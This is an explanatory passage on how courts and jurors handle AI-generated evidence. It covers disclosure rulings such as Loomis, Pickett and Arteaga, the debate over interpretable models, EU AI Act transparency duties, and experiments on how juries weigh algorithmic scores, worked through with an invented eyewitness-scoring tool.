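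The experts who spoke in Boston on 15 October had trouble separating "AI-generated" evidence from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The eyewitness points card described earlier shows why this is hard. The card is a table that an officer could fill in with a pencil. But if a phone app adds the same four numbers, the redraft's definition seems to cover it, because the app is a machine-based system that makes a prediction.

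By early November, the judiciary's project to write rules for AI looked doubtful. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026), a Law360 article, reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" it. Unless the committee revives the proposal, federal judges will have to decide for themselves how to treat the officer who reads a score from a screen.

### What three defendants asked for

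Courts have already ruled on how much of other tools a defendant may see. Their rulings vary with the tool's purpose and how much the defence asked for.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The report rated Loomis high risk. He asked for a new sentencing hearing without the score, arguing that he couldn't test its accuracy because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his argument because he had seen his scores and could check whether the program had the right answers to questions about his criminal record.

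The court did bar judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long. It also required reports to warn judges that the company keeps the method secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool treats minority defendants fairly. Because the method was secret, Loomis could check the inputs but not how the program weighted them. For the robbery witness, this would be like letting the defence confirm only that the officer typed "I'm certain" correctly. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court itself had struggled to find out how COMPAS worked.

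Corey Pickett, whom New Jersey prosecutors had charged with murder, got much more. The evidence against him included results from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. His lawyers asked for its source code, the instructions that programmers write, to prepare for a hearing on the program's reliability. The company offered to let them inspect the code under strict conditions, including a $1 million penalty if it leaked. It also argued that validation studies were the proper test and that reading all 170,000 lines would take one person eight and a half years.

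In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court required the state to provide the program's code and related documents, under an order protecting the company's secrets. The court would not take the program's reliability on trust when defence experts could look for mistakes themselves. A defence expert found such a mistake in a federal case in New York in 2016, after Judge Valerie Caproni, who now sits on the evidence committee, ordered the city's laboratory to hand over the code of its own DNA program. The program dropped some data from its calculations in a way that its users would not have known about.

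The third case is the closest to one involving an eyewitness tool. After an armed robbery at a New Jersey store, police sent an image from the surveillance footage to the New York Police Department, whose face-recognition search returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Detectives then put his picture in photo arrays, and two witnesses picked him. Although the prosecution didn't plan to use the face-recognition result at trial, Arteaga's lawyers asked for the name of the software, its error rates, the original image and any edited copies, the other candidates the search returned, and the analyst's qualifications.

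The trial judge refused, but in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) the same appeals court ruled for Arteaga. The court reasoned that how well the software worked was relevant to whether the police had found the right man and whether they had investigated anyone else. The same reasoning would apply to a detective who stopped looking for other suspects because a tool had scored the witness at 90%. But a New Jersey appeals court decided both *Pickett* and *Arteaga*, and courts elsewhere are free to disagree.

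### What each kind of access is good for

Code, data, test results and permission to run a tool answer different questions. In the robbery case, a defence expert could learn the following from each:

| Access to | What the expert can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | How the program handles words like "not", which method makes the colours, and whether it hides small effects | The weight of "eyes", unless the learned numbers come with the code |
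| Training data | Who the witnesses were, whether some lineups lacked the culprit, and how many statements mention eyes | Whether the patterns hold in real cases |
| Error rates and test results | How often scores near 75% were right, and for which witnesses | Whether this lineup resembles those in the test |
| The right to run the tool | What happens when "I remember his eyes" disappears, and how the tool does on the expert's own test cases | Why the developers' data led to that result |

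Source code matters less for a tool that learns from examples than it did for TrueAllele, whose programmers wrote out the method of calculation. The code of the invented eyewitness model would contain little more than instructions to add the weights and convert the total. The weights are in a separate file. A defendant who wins an order for source code alone might get a correct program and still not know why "eyes" lowers the score. The request should therefore also cover the learned weights, the exact version the police used, and the settings of the program that draws the colours.

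The right to run the tool is probably the most useful item on the list, because it lets an expert check both faithfulness and tool accuracy without seeing any code. But a company can make this right useless through its licensing, for example by forbidding users to publish test results or by refusing to license the tool to defence experts. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that the makers of many of the most capable forensic tools are reluctant to reveal their methods, though a hearing under Rule 707 would probably require them to.

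Few defendants could use such access without help. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi interviewed 17 people who work in American public defence about how they challenge face recognition, gunshot detectors and DNA software. The interviewees had trouble finding experts and learning how companies had developed the tools and how police had used them. They also faced judges and jurors who tended to accept the output uncritically.

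Seventeen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they suggest that an order like the one in *Pickett* is not enough on its own. A public defender with dozens of open cases still needs someone to read 170,000 lines of code, money to pay that person, and a judge willing to wait. Jin and Salehi recommend designing performance evaluations and other aids around defenders' working conditions. An independent test that any defender could cite would help more people than a separate examination of the code in each case.

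### Whether criminal courts should insist on readable models

In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, and Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who urges developers to stop explaining black boxes, argue that criminal courts should normally require interpretable models, which would avoid much of this trouble. They say the government should have to justify using a black box against someone.

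Garrett and Rudin argue that criminal justice tools don't have to be secret or complex to be accurate, because the data is often noisy and simple models have matched complex ones at predicting things like reoffending. If secrecy or complexity did make tools much better, defendants might have to accept it. They add that the Constitution entitles defendants to challenge the evidence against them, which nobody can do properly when the evidence is a calculation that no one understands. Readable models also let people catch clerical errors. Someone who can redo the sum on the points card will notice if the officer gave the witness a point for a quick choice when the choice took 20 seconds.

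One reply is that tested accuracy matters more than understanding, as the philosopher Alex John London argued for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it did work. By the same argument, a court should prefer a black box to the points card if the black box was more accurate in a fair test.

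The comparison with medicine is limited because a patient and a doctor want the same thing and can see whether the treatment helps. A defendant faces an opponent who chose the tool, and people may never learn whether the identification was correct. Aspirin also went through far more testing than any eyewitness tool has.

Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen criticise a different solution, keeping the black box and attaching an explanation. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), they argue that lawmakers who demand explainable AI expect the real reasons for a decision but get an account that a second, simpler program constructs afterwards, as LIME and SHAP do. Babic and Cohen agree with Rudin on this point. A court that won't accept an opaque score shouldn't accept it just because it comes with highlighted words.

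That leaves a choice between a readable model and a well-tested black box, and it is still unclear which is more accurate for eyewitness tools. Garrett and Rudin's evidence comes largely from tables of facts such as age and number of arrests. A witness's statement is language, where complex models have a clearer advantage. No known study has compared a card with a language model on the same real identifications. Under Garrett and Rudin's rule, the state would have to make that comparison before using the language model. This seems fair, since the state has the money and chose the tool.

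Jin and Salehi's interviews give another argument for readable models. A public defender could redo the sum on a points card in a minute, without a court order, protective agreement or paid expert, and could spend the whole expert budget on testing whether the points are sound.

### Duties on developers in the European Union

European law puts more of the burden on companies and police before a case begins. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties for "high-risk" systems, including tools that law enforcement uses to evaluate the reliability of evidence when investigating or prosecuting crimes. A program that scores an eyewitness fits that description closely. A developer can avoid the high-risk class by showing that a tool does only a minor or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but that would be hard to argue for a tool that scores the main witness.

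Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. The system's instructions must state how accurate it is, how its accuracy was tested, and which known conditions may make it less accurate. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it performs for particular groups. These instructions would contain much of what an investigator needs to check the tool's accuracy, but they go to the police, not to the suspect.

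Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The experiments described earlier suggest that the last requirement will be the hardest to meet, because people often followed wrong predictions even when a display was supposed to help them.

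Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when a decision based on such a system's output has legal effects for them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A suspect might learn that prosecutors relied on the 75% and on camera footage when they decided to charge him. The article doesn't clearly entitle him to know that "eyes" lowered the figure. National or EU law can also restrict the right to an explanation.

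The duties in Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to this class of tools from August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Police forces in Europe could therefore start using an eyewitness tool more than a year before its developer has to meet these duties.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU described what counts as an adequate explanation of an automated decision (case C-203/22). An Austrian company had refused a customer a phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. She invoked the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the company had used and how it had affected the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she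 couldn't understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the outcome.

For the robbery witness, an explanation of this kind would be "Without the remark about his eyes, the score would have been 79%." This reveals little about the rest of the model. If a company claims that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a court or data-protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose.

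A suspect can't rely on this ruling directly, because a separate EU directive governs the personal data that police use in criminal cases. That directive also gives people a right to see their data, but its list of what they must receive doesn't include the logic behind a decision.

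## How jurors weigh a machine's estimate

If an American judge admits the 75% figure into evidence, the jurors in the robbery trial will consider it alongside other evidence. They might see the number on a slide, perhaps with the coloured words below it. An expert might describe the tool and its test results, the defence would cross-examine the expert, and the judge would tell the jury how to treat the evidence.

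| What the jurors receive | What it could help them check |
|---|---|
| The number | Nothing by itself |
| The coloured words | Faithfulness, if someone has tested the colours (they may also raise questions about cue validity) |
| An expert's account of the tool and its test results | Cue validity and tool accuracy |
| Cross-examination | Weaknesses in any of these, such as a test with no innocent suspects |
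| The judge's instructions | Nothing directly, though they can suggest what to ask |
| The other evidence in the case | The individual identification |

Jurors may also never hear about the estimate. In the *Denver Law Review*, Nathan Rouse coined the term "witness-washing" for when police feed an algorithm's result into a human decision and then present the outcome as purely human. If police used the 75% this way, the jury might hear only from the witness.

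### How well people judge identifications unaided

A score can help jurors only if it adds something to their own judgment. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, measured that judgment in 487 American adults. The witnesses were volunteers who had watched a video of a laptop theft and picked someone from a six-person lineup about five minutes later. They then answered questions on camera about their confidence, their view of the thief and their memory for faces. Each of the 487 adults watched four of these recordings, two of correct identifications and two of mistaken ones, without knowing how many were correct.

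People believed 78% of the witnesses who had identified the right person and 37% of those who had picked the wrong one. Twenty-six percent of people judged all four recordings correctly, compared with the 6% expected from coin tosses.

Other experiments have found worse performance. *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them* (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol, reanalysed more than 58,000 identifications and found that fast, highly confident ones were correct over 90% of the time. But people who watched videos of real identifications from one of the thesis's experiments could not tell correct ones from mistaken ones. They considered confidence and speed, but misjudged how much effort the witnesses were making to remember. Helm and Chen's witnesses answered more questions, which may be why people judged them more accurately.

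Race also affects these judgments. *The Impact of Race on Assessor Ability to Differentiate Accurate and Inaccurate Witness Identifications* (Helm and Spearing, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,144 and 675 people assessed identifications by witnesses to a mock crime. The assessors did not take enough account of the races of the witness and the suspect, and they were especially likely to believe white witnesses who had mistakenly identified Black suspects. Black assessors were better than white assessors at telling correct identifications of Black suspects from mistaken ones.

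A simple model that used only the witness's race, the suspect's race and the witness's confidence predicted accuracy better than the assessors did. All the witnesses came from one mock-crime study, so the model might do worse elsewhere. The result is still a good argument for giving jurors some statistical help, but a weaker one for a score that depends on the suspect's race, which many people would find objectionable in a criminal trial even if it improved accuracy.

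Helm and Chen also compared the reasons people gave for their judgments. The 309 people who got at least three of the four recordings right tended to cite what the witness had said about their view, their memory for strangers or how difficult the choice was. The other 178 more often mentioned hesitation, consistency or the amount of detail in the witness's description. This is a reason to be wary of an AI that writes, "The witness recalled a specific detail, which suggests a clear memory," because the less accurate group reasoned in much the same way. The comparison doesn't prove, however, that attention to detail caused their mistakes.

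### Warnings and benchmarks

Courts have usually relied on judges' warnings to improve these judgments. A good warning would make jurors doubt mistaken witnesses more than correct ones. A warning that makes them doubt all witnesses equally may still prevent some wrongful convictions, but it doesn't help them tell which witnesses are mistaken.

Helm and Chen compared two kinds of instruction with no instruction. One was a traditional warning that an honest, convincing witness may be wrong. The other gave average accuracy rates from earlier research, in which identifications were correct about 65% of the time when the witness had low confidence, 75% when confidence was moderate and 95% when it was high.

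Neither instruction significantly changed how often people were right about correct identifications or about mistaken ones. The traditional warning seemed to make people slightly more sceptical of both kinds.

A juror who took the benchmarks literally would have judged every identification correct, since even the lowest figure is above 50%. Half of the identifications in this experiment were mistaken, so that juror would have been right only 50% of the time, compared with about 70% for the people who took part. The instruction included a caveat that the figures were averages and might not fit the cases at hand. But jurors who hear an AI's score would face the same difficulty if nobody could tell them the local base rate of correct identifications.

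*Effects of Jury Warnings on Perceptions of Eyewitness Credibility and Defendant Guilt* (Pennekamp and Rubínová, 2025) compared three warnings: a general one, one that covered the link between confidence and accuracy, and one that added that people interpret the same words differently. Participants read about a witness who viewed three lineups and expressed low, medium or high confidence after each. The choice of warning did not detectably change how credible they found the witness or how likely they thought the defendant was to be guilty. They also failed to distinguish between low and medium confidence, so they might not hear much difference between "I think it's him" and "I'm fairly sure".

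Teaching jurors how to evaluate evidence may work better than giving them general warnings. Helm and Chen review the experiments in which instructions made people better at telling strong identification evidence from weak, and all of those instructions taught or trained people instead of warning them generally. Those experiments used scripted evidence, not real identifications. LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023) report in *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors Evaluate Forensic Expert Testimony* that a video helped with evidence from human forensic experts. A court could show a similar video about AI scores, but the video would need testing first.

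### Mock juries and algorithms

No known experiment has given mock jurors an AI's score for an eyewitness, with or without an explanation. Public defenders say jurors tend to accept a machine's output uncritically, but few experiments have tested this.

In the most relevant study, *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023), people read testimony about an attempted robbery in which the only evidence was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and the defendant's gun. A human examiner reported a match, a non-match or an inconclusive result. Some people also read that an algorithm had made the same comparison and given a score between 0 and 1, which always supported the examiner. One of the algorithm's developers then testified about how it worked and what its limits were. Half of the versions included pictures, and the illustrated versions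 with the algorithm also had charts of its scores for different parts of the bullets.

Among the 569 people in the analysis, the examiner's conclusion made a large difference. After a match, 62% would have convicted, compared with 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% after a non-match. Rogers and Vanderplas detected no effect of the algorithm or the pictures on how reliable, credible or scientific people found the evidence. But these ratings were so high in every version that an effect had little room to appear. For example, 89% of people gave the examiner's comparison one of the top two ratings for reliability.

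People found the algorithm harder to understand than the examiner's method. Of the 259 who read about the algorithm, 61% rated their understanding of it at 4 or 5 out of 5, while 81% rated their understanding of the examiner's method that highly. These ratings are self-reported, and someone who feels they understand an algorithm may be wrong.

Some people also kept the score separate from guilt. On average, those who heard about a match but wouldn't convict put the probability that the gun was used at 76% and the probability that the defendant committed the crime at 60%. They saw that someone else could have fired the gun. That distinction is harder to make with an eyewitness score, because if the identification is right, the defendant is the robber.

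The algorithm's result in this experiment never conflicted with the examiner's, and no participant read about a poorly tested version. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether charts help jurors tell a sound tool from a poor one. Researchers could test this by giving some mock juries a well-tested eyewitness tool and others a poorly tested one, and showing the coloured words to half of each group. They could then see whether the colours raise trust in only the well-tested tool or in both.

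*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments on sentencing advice, each with more than 1,700 Japanese participants. Participants read about a murder case in which a judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, or the reverse. Swapping the recommendations made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that jurors may treat an AI's opinion as equal to a judge's in some contexts. But the judge and the AI always disagreed, so the result would look the same if participants had ignored both. The AI also gave no reasons for its recommendation.

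*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment that varied what people learned about an AI. It found that showing people the model's performance and uncertainty can discourage them from blindly following its accusations. But as the title indicates, people also rejected confident accusations that were right. A jury told about a tool's error rate might likewise become more cautious without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

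More evidence may come from a planned student study in Texas, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making*, which will compare face-recognition evidence with a human eyewitness. Some other research on AI and juries uses language models in place of jurors, so it can't show a court how people will react. University of Reading's *AI shows promise in evaluating complex forensic evidence* (2025) describes one such project, which repeated an earlier jury experiment with language models as the participants.

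### Track records and good explanations

Most experiments on whether jurors use a track record concern human experts. Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The Impact of Proficiency Testing Information and Error Aversions*, told a nationally representative sample of American adults how well a fingerprint examiner had done on a proficiency test. The examiner's performance affected how much weight people gave the examiner's opinion. This is encouraging because jurors could use the same kind of information about an AI tool.

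But it made no difference whether the examiner's errors were false matches, missed matches or a mixture. For someone accused on the strength of a match, false matches are the errors that matter. The same is true of a tool that marks identifications as reliable. In this invented example, two tools each assess 100 correct identifications and 100 mistaken ones:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications marked reliable | 95 | 65 |
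| Mistaken identifications marked reliable | 35 | 5 |
| Right answers out of 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Share of marked identifications that are correct | 73% | 93% |

Both tools are "80% accurate", but Tool A puts a defendant at much greater risk. An expert should therefore tell the jury both how often the tool is right overall and how often it marks mistaken witnesses as reliable.

Jurors can also miss very large differences between numbers. Rogers and Vanderplas cite a 2018 experiment by Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich in which people read the output of a program that assesses fingerprints. The program reported how many times more likely the observed similarity was if the prints had the same source than if they had different sources. People's estimates of the chance that the suspect had left the print didn't differ significantly whether the figure was 10 or 100,000. If the other evidence put that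 chance at 1 in 1,000, a figure of 10 would raise it to about 1%, and 100,000 would raise it to about 99%.

The format of a number also affects how people weigh it. In a study of DNA evidence by Koehler, also cited by Rogers and Vanderplas, people were more likely to believe that the suspect was the source of the DNA when they read a probability than when they read the same number as a frequency. Of those given the probability, 42% correctly worked out how many people in a population of 500,000 would match, compared with 61% of those given the frequency. If tests show that the tool's score is calibrated, it may therefore be better to present the result as "of every 100 identifications with this score, about 25 are wrong" than as "75%".

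According to the University of Virginia School of Law, Garrett says judges should focus more on error rates and proficiency than on how experts phrase their conclusions, because "once the jury hears it is a match, they think it's a match". Research on firearms testimony, summarized by the forensic statistics research centre CSAFE, supports him. People convicted more often when a human examiner declared a match, but the exact wording of the conclusion didn't change verdicts, except that the much more cautious "cannot be excluded" seemed to make a difference.

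Jurors don't always give testing the weight it deserves. In an experiment by Schweitzer, described by the National Institute of Justice, a forensic scientist's experience appeared to influence people more than the method's scientific validation did, though it didn't seem to change verdicts. Jurors might similarly credit a tool with the experience of the psychologist who presents it.

Jurors' familiarity with a technique also affects how much weight they give it. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 897 people written testimony about either fingerprints or a new technique for comparing voices. The odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times higher with fingerprints. An eyewitness tool would also be new to jurors, so they might at first give it less weight than its test results justify.

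A clear explanation can make an expert more impressive without adding any information. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three experiments in which a total of 1,853 people read a human expert's testimony that DNA from a murder victim's car matched the defendant. In each experiment, people who found the explanation more satisfying were more likely to convict. That alone doesn't show the explanation persuaded them, because people who already thought the defendant was guilty may have been easier to satisfy.

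In the third experiment, half of the 738 participants read a clear, confident account from the expert, and the others read a hesitant one full of "like", with the same essential content. The clear account raised ratings of the expert's expertise by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. It had no detectable overall effect on verdicts, although people who rated the expertise higher were more likely to convict. Both accounts were fairly satisfying, so a bigger difference in delivery might affect verdicts. Language models write fluently whether or not the reasons they give are faithful, so an AI's written reasons could also make it seem more expert.

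None of these experiments directly compares a tool's track record with an explanation of its method. On this evidence, a track record is better to give a jury, because jurors respond to it and it bears on whether the tool is right.

### Twelve jurors and a second expert

Most of the people in these experiments judged alone, while jurors deliberate. If each of 12 jurors had a 63% chance of recognizing a mistaken identification, as in Helm and Chen's study, and they made their mistakes independently, a majority would recognize it 74% of the time and the vote would be tied another 15% of the time. But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because all 12 jurors watch the same witness, and a witness who fools one juror will probably fool others.

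Discussion could also make things worse. In Helm and Chen's study, people who were surer of their judgments were more often right when the witness's identification was correct, but not when it was mistaken. Confident jurors tend to be more persuasive, so a juror who correctly doubts a witness may give in to someone who is surer but wrong. No known study has tested whether deliberation helps jurors assess an AI's score.

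A defence expert might do more. CSAFE's *Mt. Everest* (2021) describes a mock-trial experiment by Mitchell and Garrett with 1,000 participants. It presents opposing experts, who can explain the risk of error or give contrary evidence, as a way for courts to counter jurors' faith in fingerprint evidence. But a second expert's warning could have the same weakness as a judge's. In an experiment by Martire and Kemp, cited by Helm and Chen, experts told people either that a witness's confidence is a good sign of accuracy or that it is unrelated to accuracy. Neither version appreciably changed how well people judged identifications.

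An expert on an AI tool could give the jury more specific information, such as the tool's error rate for witnesses like the one in the robbery trial. Researchers also haven't tested whether jurors would use it to tell a good tool from a bad one.
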